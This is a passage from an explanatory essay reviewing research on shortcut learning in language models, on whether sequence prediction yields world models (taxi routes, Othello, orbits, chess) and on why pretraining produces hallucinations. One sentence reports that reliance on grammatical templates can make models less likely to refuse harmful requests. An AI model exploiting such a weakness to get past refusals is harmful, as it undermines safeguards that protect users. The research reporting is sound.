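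Pretraining also helped with less artificial changes. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained models on one kind of text and tested them on another, for example training on short reviews by film critics and testing on long reviews by the public. After learning inference from telephone conversations, BERT scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On a different task, judging how similar two sentences are, an older kind of network lost over 35% of its performance after such a shift, while RoBERTa improved slightly.

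Larger versions of BERT showed no clear advantage in these tests, losing as much performance as smaller ones when the text changed. More varied pretraining data did seem to help. The two sets of results are compatible because the studies measure different things. A shortcut such as word matching may work just as well after a change from telephone calls to letters, but HANS includes examples designed to make it fail.

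These results count against the view that pretraining supplies only shortcuts. But pretraining was not enough by itself. As with the coloured digits, the model needed some training data in which the shortcut failed.

### When grammar signals the subject

A subtler shortcut relies on the grammar of a question. "Where is Paris located?" follows the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A recurring sequence of parts of speech like this is called a syntactic template. If training questions with this template are mostly about geography, a model can learn to predict a geographical answer from the template alone. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that answered "France" both to this question and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless string with a similar grammatical pattern.

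They treat a template as a misleading signal of a subject area when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole. Suppose a template appears in 30% of geography questions but only 2% of all questions, and that geography makes up 5% of the data. The share of questions with this template that are about geography is then

0.30 × 0.05 / 0.02 = 75%

A model that guessed the subject from the template alone would be right three times in four.

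To test whether training creates this dependence, the researchers took facts from a Wikipedia-based collection, such as a place's country or a creative work's genre. They wrote a template for each kind of fact, keeping the wording vague so that it wouldn't reveal the subject. A place, for example, "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" its country. The researchers then fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples.

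In the test, the models had to complete facts using either the template for that kind of fact or one from another subject area. A country question might now have the form that training had reserved for genres. The researchers also varied the wording within each template. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had these results:

| Wording | Template from the same subject area | Template from another subject area |
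|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Key words replaced by synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Key words replaced by antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 84% | 50% |

The smaller models showed similar drops. With the wording used in training, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% in the smallest model and from 92% to 51% in the middle one, so increasing model size did not prevent the drop.

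The high score with antonyms is a bad sign, because a model that followed the meaning should change its answer when the sentence means the opposite. The low score with random words, however, shows that grammar alone was not enough to produce the answer, despite the example of "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

The drop between subject areas is harder to interpret because the sentences were so vague. "Paris has an association with" could continue with a country, a river or a painter. In the training data, only the template indicated which kind of answer to give, so relying on it was reasonable. The experiment shows that models readily learn to treat grammar as a signal of subject, but not that they would follow the grammar when the words make the subject plain.

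Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models they had not trained. They used FlanV2, a collection that builds instructions by inserting examples into a fixed set of templates. One task was to judge whether a tweet was positive or negative. For each example, they tried every available template. They classed the templates that led to a correct answer as familiar and the rest as unfamiliar, then replaced words in both groups with synonyms.

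On the tweets, OLMo-2's accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% for familiar templates to 48% for unfamiliar ones, GPT-4o's from 69% to 36%, and GPT-4o mini's from 100% to 44%. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick scored 33% in both conditions. On a second task, natural language inference, the first three models again did worse with unfamiliar templates, while Llama's accuracy fell only from 84% to 81%. Shaib and colleagues suggest that Llama had memorised the examples.

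This evidence is weaker than the size of the drops suggests. The researchers sorted the templates by whether the model had answered correctly, so a near copy of a successful prompt would tend to do better whatever the reason for the original success. Under their own criteria, a model that relies on grammar must do well on familiar templates even when the words make no sense. OLMo-2 scored only 46% on the tweets with antonyms and 15% with random words, which fits a dependence on particular words at least as well as a dependence on grammar. The researchers call their results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative because they can't confirm that either model was trained on FlanV2. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

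The dependence can also affect safety, because Shaib and colleagues found that it can make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### From GPT-4 to 2026

*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combined the three HANS rules with three other distractions in a collection of tests called Shortcut Suite. GPT-4, then a leading model, correctly answered 100% of the pairs where the broadest word-matching rule fails, compared with 16% for BERT. HANS had been public for years, so GPT-4 may have seen it in training, but it still scored only 74% on pairs where the hypothesis was a misleading stretch of words from the premise.

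A simpler change lowered accuracy more. Adding a true but irrelevant statement, such as "and green is not red", to the end of each hypothesis doesn't alter the correct answer, but it reduced GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 54%. The model answered "contradiction" more often, as it would if it associated negative words with that label.

Larger models did not reliably do better. Yuan and colleagues gave three versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 a few solved examples and then tested them on pairs for which the grammatical-unit rule gives the wrong answer. The model with 7 billion parameters got 33% right, the 13-billion model 12%, and the 70-billion model 2%. Without the examples, accuracy did not consistently fall with size.

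Asking a model to reason step by step often reduced the problem. It raised GPT-4's score on the grammatical-unit pairs from 80% to 94%, but lowered its score on the misleading stretches from 74% to 61%. The models' stated confidence was high throughout, rarely below 60%, and they were most overconfident on the data with shortcuts.

All of these models are now old. Newer ones still have trouble with reworded requests, as the Princeton tests of agents showed. But accuracy can fall after rewording for many reasons, so the drop doesn't identify the cue a model relied on.

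Finding that cue takes a more controlled experiment. In MNLI, for example, the word "never" is associated with contradiction, but this is a fact about the data, and a model trained on them may or may not use it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe an automated way to find out:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that tests whether a text has the pattern.
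2. The system runs this code on the training data. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier predicts that label too often when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. Another language model makes a small edit that removes the pattern and keeps the correct answer the same. If the classifier's probability for the label falls consistently across many such pairs, the classifier was using the pattern.

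The method resembles what Pfungst did when he controlled the cue himself. On MNLI, it confirmed that BERT used nine of ten suspected patterns and RoBERTa used six. BERT used patterns linked to contradiction that RoBERTa did not. The method found no patterns in use in classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, which shows that a correlation in the data does not always become a shortcut in the model.

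The method is limited because it can detect only the patterns that the first model proposes, and because it depends on language models to judge whether an edit has kept the correct answer the same. Ravuru and Srivastava also applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, which are much older classifiers than the models in current chat assistants.

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, whether hospital discharge summaries recorded each of 16 diseases. They then switched one word that gave the patient's gender and left the medical evidence unchanged. The model's answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. The rate was highest for hypertension, and it was 35.1% for diabetes.

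If the answer changes, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, so the test can expose an error without a doctor's diagnosis. Sakib and colleagues also measured which answer the model favoured at successive layers of its network. In one large group of errors, these measurements mostly pointed to the correct answer, although the model gave the wrong one. This resembles BERT's failure to use its grammatical information. The researchers used the measurements to adjust some answers without further training, which reduced the changes for hypertension to 38%.

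### Equal scores, different rules

BERT and RoBERTa learned from the same MNLI examples but came to rely on different patterns. Even two copies of one model can differ in this way. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Several rules fit the training data and do equally well on the ordinary test, so a model may learn any of them in training. Models that learn different rules get similar scores on that test, but their scores differ when conditions change.

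Tu and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times, changing only the random starting conditions. For the base version of BERT, the standard deviation in accuracy across the five runs was 0.1 percentage points on MNLI and 3.4 points on HANS. During training, MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes through the data, while HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stopped once MNLI accuracy levelled off would have chosen a model that relied more on word matching than one trained for longer.

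The ordinary test is a poor way to detect reliance on word matching. At the rate Tu and colleagues found in the training data, 10,000 random MNLI questions would include about 19 counterexamples to word matching. A model that got all 19 wrong would lose 0.19 percentage points. That loss would be hard to detect, because a score near 84% on 10,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.37 points from the choice of questions alone.

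This weakens the case for the common practice of picking the model with the best test score. If several candidates score within a fraction of a point of each other, their scores are almost no help in predicting which will fail when a correlation no longer holds.

### Well-calibrated shortcuts

A model's confidence can be just as misleading as its score. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group predictions by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's size:

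ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. Suppose a model makes 600 predictions with 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 400 with 70% confidence, of which 70% are right. Its error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.03.

The formula for calibration error does not take into account how the model reached its answers. The learner in the first worked example follows a cue that is right 95% of the time. If it always states 95% confidence, its calibration error is zero. Suppose the cue changes but the learner keeps the same rule and the same confidence. If the cue becomes random, the learner is right half the time and its error rises to 0.45. If the cue reverses, the error rises to 0.90.

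Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for this pattern in five fine-tuned models of BERT's generation on eight classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if the words that influenced it most were also among the 5% most strongly associated with the predicted label. When the models sorted news articles by topic, between 92% and 97% of predictions were shortcut-based, yet the calibration error was only 0.01. The share was similar for hate speech detection, but the calibration error was between 0.36 and 0.48, because the shortcuts that usually gave the right answer for news often gave the wrong one for hate speech.

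The word "oil" is usually a good sign of a business story, but a rule based on it can fail. A model filed a news article about the United States seeking better relations with "oil-rich Venezuela" under business, when it belonged under world news.

Bihani and Rayz go further and argue that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts. Their data don't support this consistently. When five models sorted questions by type, BERT had both the highest share of shortcut-based predictions and the worst calibration. They also define shortcuts so broadly that "awesome" would count as one for recognising a positive review, even though the word does express approval.

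Some of the calibration figures also look odd. On film reviews, the models scored about 0.9 on a measure similar to accuracy, but their calibration errors were around 0.45. With two possible answers, a model's confidence in its choice is never below 50%, so an error that large is hard to explain and may come from how the researchers measured confidence. The news results are enough to support the weaker conclusion that a model can be well calibrated on familiar data while relying heavily on shortcuts.

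Confidence could still help if it fell on unfamiliar text, because the model could then abstain. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by giving film-review classifiers other kinds of text, including newsgroup posts and sentences meant for translation. Older models were often more confident on this unfamiliar text than on real reviews. Pretrained models' confidence separated the two better than chance in every case, but not cleanly. Even perfect detection of unfamiliar text might not catch the failures on HANS, whose short sentences use common words and look much like ordinary English.

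## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: whether prediction yields a model of the world

One reply to the critics was that predicting whole sequences, unlike choosing one of a few labels, forces a system to learn a world model. Researchers test this claim in small domains such as street grids and board games, where they know the true states and rules and can compare them with what the system has learned.

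### Learning Manhattan from directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on taxi routes in Manhattan. The city's records give only the start and end of each ride, so the researchers generated the routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". The models never saw the map and learned only to predict the next item in the list.

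The researchers trained a separate model on each of three kinds of route:

- the shortest route between two points (2.9 million sequences)
- the shortest route after random changes to the street lengths, to imitate traffic (31 million)
- a random walk through the streets (91 million)

For new pairs of origin and destination, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

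### Two tests from automata theory

A street map can be described as a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite set of states with a rule that gives the next state for every permitted step. In the taxi example, each state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

Researchers had usually tested such models by checking whether the top prediction was a legal step. A model that permits exactly the legal steps in every state has recovered the whole automaton, but a model can be nearly perfect on this test and have learned nothing. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full.

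The researchers' own tests draw on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. In the smallest automaton for a set of valid sequences, any two different states have at least one continuation that is valid from one and invalid from the other. That continuation may be many steps long, so a test of only the next step can miss the difference.

1. **Same state (compression).** Take two routes that lead to the same intersection with the same destination. Any directions that are valid after one are valid after the other, so the model should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first route and check them after the second. A single mismatch gives the pair a score of 0.
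2. **Different states (distinction).** Take two routes that lead to different states, and find the shortest continuations that are valid only after the first. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts only after the first. Precision runs the other way. It is the share of the continuations the model accepts only after the first route that really are valid only there.

The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1%. A model with a perfect map would score 1 on every measure.

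| Training routes | Top direction is legal | Same state | Different states: precision | Different states: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | almost 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The models did hold information about where the taxi was. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the current intersection from a model's internal values. It was right at least 91% of the time for all three models.

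The same-state test is strict. A pair fails if one step has a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other, a difference that might never affect a real journey. The researchers therefore also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, adding a false street only when no real one fit the directions. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. For comparison, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just random errors in following an accurate map.

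### What happens when the taxi has to turn off

Vafa and colleagues tested whether the bad maps mattered by forcing detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable. The table gives the share of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
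| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The drop from 99% to 69% suggests that the model failed on nearly every route that had a detour. The shortest-route sequences contain about 38 directions on average, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about 0.99^38 = 68% of routes have no detour. That is almost the same as the model's 69% success rate.

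The random-walk model's map was also incoherent, yet the model still performed well with a detour at every second step. Its training routes were full of arbitrary turns, so detours resembled its training data. It was also larger than the shortest-route model and had far more data, but size alone doesn't explain the result, since the traffic model was just as large and did no better than the shortest-route model. An incomplete world model can evidently be good enough for one kind of distribution shift but not another. When the researchers picked origins and destinations uniformly at random, instead of following the pattern of the training data, the share of valid routes fell from over 95% to about 80% for the random-walk model and 65% for the traffic model.

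### Othello-GPT and its board

The best evidence that prediction can produce a world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of the discs elsewhere on the board, and a list of past moves does not give those colours directly.

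Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its only input was the names of the squares played, in order. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

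A probe could read the board from the model's internal values with errors on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. But a probe may find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues adjusted the internal values until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then looked at which moves the model predicted. If the model used the encoded board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the board with that disc changed.

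The predictions did change to match the edited board. Over 1,000 positions, they contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked on 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it. The model can't have memorised the right moves for these boards, because no training game could have contained them.

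Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the encoding was simpler than Li and colleagues had thought. The model records each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Using these categories, a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the internal values, read the board with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% using black and white. Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's recorded owner by adding a fixed set of numbers to the internal values, which left 0.10 errors per position. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the board's layout.

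Othello-GPT also passes the tests that the taxi models failed. Vafa and colleagues found that it scored 0.98 on the same-state test, with 0.99 precision and 1.00 recall on different states. Substituting other legal moves, the equivalent of the taxi detours, hardly affected it. But a second version, trained on championship games, scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same three measures. When the researchers replaced 10% of its moves at random, only 5% of its games remained legal.

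So prediction teaches more than shortcuts, and what it teaches depends heavily on the training data. The championship set was much smaller, at about 140,000 games, which may explain part of the difference. But experts also make only sensible moves, just as the shortest routes contain only efficient turns. To predict such data, a model hardly needs to distinguish impossible moves or turns from merely unwise ones. Most human writing is purposeful too, so in this respect a language model's training text may be closer to the championship games than to the random ones.

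Even Othello-GPT doesn't always use its internal representation of the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often computed the legal moves before it had finished computing the board. They suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Editing the internal board still changed its late-game moves in the expected way, so it probably uses both methods.

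### Orbits without gravity

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model trained to predict orbits learns something like Newton's law.

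A model trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions, predicted new orbits almost perfectly. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position.

To find out what the model had learned, they developed the inductive-bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data fit several. The probe works as follows:

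1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input.
2. Make a small dataset in which the output depends only on the state. In a board game, for example, give each position a random label of 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset and record its predictions for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with many datasets. The researchers used 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
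5. Check whether inputs in the same state tend to get the same prediction, and whether inputs in different states tend to get different ones.

If a copy relies on the board, then after learning that one sequence of moves has the label 1, it should give the same label to any other sequence that leads to the same position. For orbits, the state is the planets' masses and their positions and velocities relative to the sun. The researchers measured how similar the model's predictions were for different states and compared the results with those for a learner that was given the true state. The orbit model often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

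They also fine-tuned the model to predict gravitational force directly. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest badly. In a larger test, a program searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't include the distance. The program found Newton's law all five times when it was instead given predictions from a simple method that had access to the true states and copied the forces from the most similar known cases.

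No model could work out the strength of the force on a light planet from its positions alone, because the planet's mass has no effect on its path. The force is proportional to that mass, and the acceleration is the force divided by it. The researchers therefore included two known forces from every test orbit in the training data, so that the model had only to infer the effect of distance.

The evidence on Othello is more mixed than the headline result suggests. On the probe, a pretrained Othello model scored no better than an untrained copy of the same network. But when Vafa and colleagues trained both to say which colour had more discs, the pretrained model was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%, so pretraining had clearly taught it something about the board that helped with a new task. They also found that their models tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves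 were legal on both. Training on moves would be expected to produce this, because it doesn't penalize a model for confusing two boards until they lead to different moves.

### A rebuttal from 2026

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit model's failure to how its builders presented the data. The builders had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were as unrelated to the model as two distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model represented space only roughly. A linear probe for the coordinates reached an R² of 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect fit. A model must represent distance accurately to compute a force that depends on it.

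They trained new models on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to past positions so that the models learned to tolerate their own small errors. They also varied how many past positions a model could use. In principle two are enough, because for a short time step Δt

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration follows from the force. A model limited to two positions encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.999. A model that could use 100 positions encoded the force less well, at about 0.9, but it encoded the shape of the ellipse at 0.998. The first had learned something like Newton's method and the second something like Kepler's.

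This is a good answer to the claim that such networks can't represent physical law. But it also helps the critics, because the Keplerian model made better predictions. Fitting a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than calculating from two. Training for accuracy therefore favoured the geometric description, and the researchers obtained the Newtonian one by restricting the model in a way they knew would suit the physics. An ellipse is correct for any planet that orbits a single star, so it is hardly a shortcut like the hospital's metal token. But unlike Newton's law, it would fail if a second star came near.

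Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, which can't show that a model uses what it encodes. They did not test whether their Newtonian model could apply the force to a new task, which was the original complaint. Their data were also simpler, since gravity had the same strength in every system.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

A model may also use a large collection of rules that each cover part of a problem, rather than a full world model or a single shortcut. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, conclude that language models do arithmetic this way, with a "bag of heuristics". They classified individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, by the patterns they respond to. For example, one neuron favours the answers 5, 05 and 005, and they linked it to results between 4 and 6. It also favours some unrelated numbers, such as 948,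 so it would do arithmetic poorly on its own.

Rules like this can still combine to produce exact answers. For 47 + 35, suppose one rule favours every answer from 80 to 89, and another favours every answer that ends in 2. Only 82 satisfies both, though neither rule adds the numbers. If the first rule favoured the wrong range, the model might answer 72 or 92, which would be an odd mistake for a person who had got the last digit right.

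The finding weakens the critics' opponents' argument that a model which sees too many sums to memorise can improve only by learning to add, because it can also improve by acquiring more partial rules. The orbit model may have done something similar, since its predictions implied a different law for each sample. Vafa and colleagues also cite an analysis that found a bag of heuristics in Othello-GPT, although the editing experiments show that at least some of those heuristics use the model's internal encoding of the board.

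Partial rules can be accurate wherever enough of them overlap, but it is hard to make them reliable because nobody has a list of the gaps. A programmer can prove that a known method of addition works for every pair of numbers, while someone testing thousands of overlapping rules can only try examples. The gaps are likely to be in cases that were rare in training and are also rare in the tests.

### Looking for the gaps on purpose

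Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such gaps in chess. They call a model sound if it never makes an illegal move after a legal sequence. They trained 24 models on 500,000 to 16 million games, some played by people or chess programs and others generated at random. On ordinary test games, the models trained on the most data made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time.

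The researchers then had each model play against an adversary from 1,000 openings. The adversary always chose the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Every model made an illegal move in at least one game, and most did so in nearly every game.

A model trained by ordinary prediction on 16 million human games did comparatively well, but it did much worse after unfamiliar openings. The table gives the share of games in which it made an illegal move.

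| Opening | Against random legal moves | Against the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| From its training games | 11% | just under 40% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 67% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 86% |

The first column of results is the fairer guide to ordinary use because few real opponents choose their moves to confuse a program. Even in that column, changing the opening raised the failure rate from about one game in nine to one in two. More training data lowered the failure rate in every setting. But training on random games did not have the effect it had in Othello. A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against the adversary. Many models also became unreliable after move 150, the length of the longest games in their training data, although the rules of chess do not depend on the length of the game.

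Balogh and Jelasity also found little connection between the board that a probe could recover from a model and the moves the model made. This seems to conflict with the editing results in Othello, but the reason may be that the two studies examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity looked only at the last layer, where the move is almost decided, while Li and colleagues began their edits in the middle layers.

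### From small models to language models

Most of these models had between 86 million and 1.5 billion parameters and learned from a single kind of sequence. A large language model's training text, by contrast, often states the rules. The taxi models had to infer Manhattan's streets from directions alone, but a language model is also trained on descriptions of them.

Language models can apply rules inconsistently even when the rules are stated. Vafa and colleagues gave eight models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the seating. The researchers then gave it different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether a further statement could be true. It should have given the same answers for both sets, but it scored 0.21 on this same-state test. The best of the eight models scored 0.53.

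In their orbit study, Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force experiment on three reasoning models from 2025, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given a planet's path and ten values of the force, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the models' training text covers Newton's law at length. The researchers did not tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise the problem. They might have done much better if asked to apply the law by name. The experiment covered only five solar systems and no later models, so its results are suggestive at best.

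These results do not seriously weaken the critics' second premise, that much of what helps a model predict is a shortcut, but they refute the stronger claim that prediction teaches nothing else. They also affect the fourth premise, about later training. The pretrained Othello model learned to count discs far better than an untrained one because it had already encoded much of the board. The orbit model did not learn gravity from examples of forces, perhaps because it had encoded distance too poorly. How much fine-tuning can repair therefore depends partly on what the model encoded during pretraining, which a high score on the original task does little to reveal.

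## Birthdays: why pretraining produces false statements

Other people's birthdays give a model no clue to a stranger's, so it can't work out the date the way it can work out the rules of Othello from enough examples. Unless the date was in the training text, the model has to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the paper's four authors, and told it to reply only if it knew. His birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

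The researchers, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that pretraining leads a model to make false statements even if every sentence in its training text is true. They argue that later training fails to remove these statements because most tests of AI models reward guessing. According to Georgia Tech, *Nature* is due to publish an article by the same researchers, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*.

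### From writing statements to judging them

The proof compares writing true statements with telling true statements from false ones. A model trained only to write can also judge, because it gives every statement a probability, and one can count a statement as true if that probability is high enough. A model that seldom writes falsehoods must give them low probabilities, so it would also be a good judge. It follows that where no judge can do well, as with unknown birthdays, the model must sometimes write falsehoods. The theorem makes this exact:

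err ≥ 2 × err(valid?) − |V|/|E| − δ

- **V** is the set of valid statements and **E** the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each.
- **err** is the probability that a statement the model generates is false.
- **err(valid?)** is the model's error rate as a judge. Half the test statements come from the training distribution, so they are true, and half are random picks from E. The model accepts a statement as valid if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
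- **δ** (delta) measures how far the model departs from its training distribution. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the statements it accepts and the share of the training distribution that those statements make up.

To prove this, suppose the judge accepts 3% of all false statements. Each accepted false statement has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates one of them more than 3% of the time.

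If the true statements that the judge rejects make up 20% of the training distribution, the model also gives 20% of its probability to rejected statements, give or take the mismatch δ. True statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest goes to false statements. The two shares, 3% and 20%, add up to twice the judge's error rate, because each comes from half of the test. Their sum can be at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which is the theorem rearranged.

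Suppose writers mention 1,000 people equally often, but 200 of them happen to be missing from the training text. The model has learned the other 800 people's birthdays and gives all 365 dates equal probability for each missing person.

- Each statement about a missing person has a probability of 1/365,000. The threshold is 1/364,000, because there are 364 false dates for each of the 1,000 people. The judge therefore rejects all statements about the missing people, including the 200 true ones.
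- It rejects 20% of the true statements and accepts no false ones, so err(valid?) is 10%.
- |V|/|E| is 1,000/364,000, or about 0.3%, and δ is 0.

The theorem gives a lower bound of 20% − 0.3% = 19.7%. The model's actual error rate is 19.9%, because 20% of the time it picks a person whose birthday is missing from the training data, and it then guesses the right date once in 365 tries.

### Counting the facts that appear once

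Counting the people whose birthdays appear exactly once in a training text gives an estimate of how often further birthday statements would concern people missing from it, even without a list of those people. Suppose a text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it. If one statement is removed at random and treated as new, the chance that the remaining text doesn't give that person's birthday is 200 in 1,000. About 20% of any further statements should therefore concern people who are new to the text. The statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing, so it is known as Good–Turing estimation.

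Kalai and Santosh Vempala applied it to language models in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The later paper extends the result to models that answer questions and to training text that includes "I don't know".

The number of once-seen people matters in this rule because it indicates how many people the text never mentions, and those are the ones the model has to guess about. The model may still get the once-seen people right, since it may have memorised their birthdays. The rule also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them, so a user who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more false answers.

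"About" covers some corrections that matter when there is little data. With s for the share of statements that are once-seen and N for the number of training statements, the bound for birthdays is

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

and it holds with a probability of at least 99%. For s = 20% and δ = 0, it gives these values:

| Birthday statements in the training text | Lowest possible error rate |
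|---|---|
| 10,000 | no limit |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The bound can't be much stronger than this, because Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated model would have an error rate of at most about 20.1% with 100 million statements.

### Why spelling and capital cities escape

Pretrained models rarely misspell words. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, explains why by comparing two ways of labelling photographs of pets. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", but no algorithm can learn to predict the pets' birthdays, even if the photographs are labelled with them. Spelling follows patterns, as cats and dogs do, so a judge can learn it with an error rate close to zero, and the theorem then sets no useful minimum on misspellings.

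Models avoid errors about capital cities for another reason. Nothing about the word "France" suggests "Paris", so the fact is nearly as arbitrary as a birthday, but the training text repeats it so often that models learn it. For the same reason, large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

A pattern in the data doesn't help a model that can't represent it. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind", because its only input is "out of". If half the sentences begin with "She" and half with "He", it will be wrong at least half the time. Newer models can have similar trouble counting letters. DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, perhaps because it receives the word as tokens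 such as "EEP" rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

These cases connect the theorem with the critics' argument about shortcuts, because a model whose rules were too crude to separate true statements from false ones would also write false ones. But the birthday case involves no shortcut. A robot with cameras, hands and a perfect understanding of physics would still have to be told a stranger's birthday, so grounding in perception and action would not prevent this error. To avoid it, the system has to learn the date from somewhere or decline to answer.

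### Why a pretrained model doesn't decline

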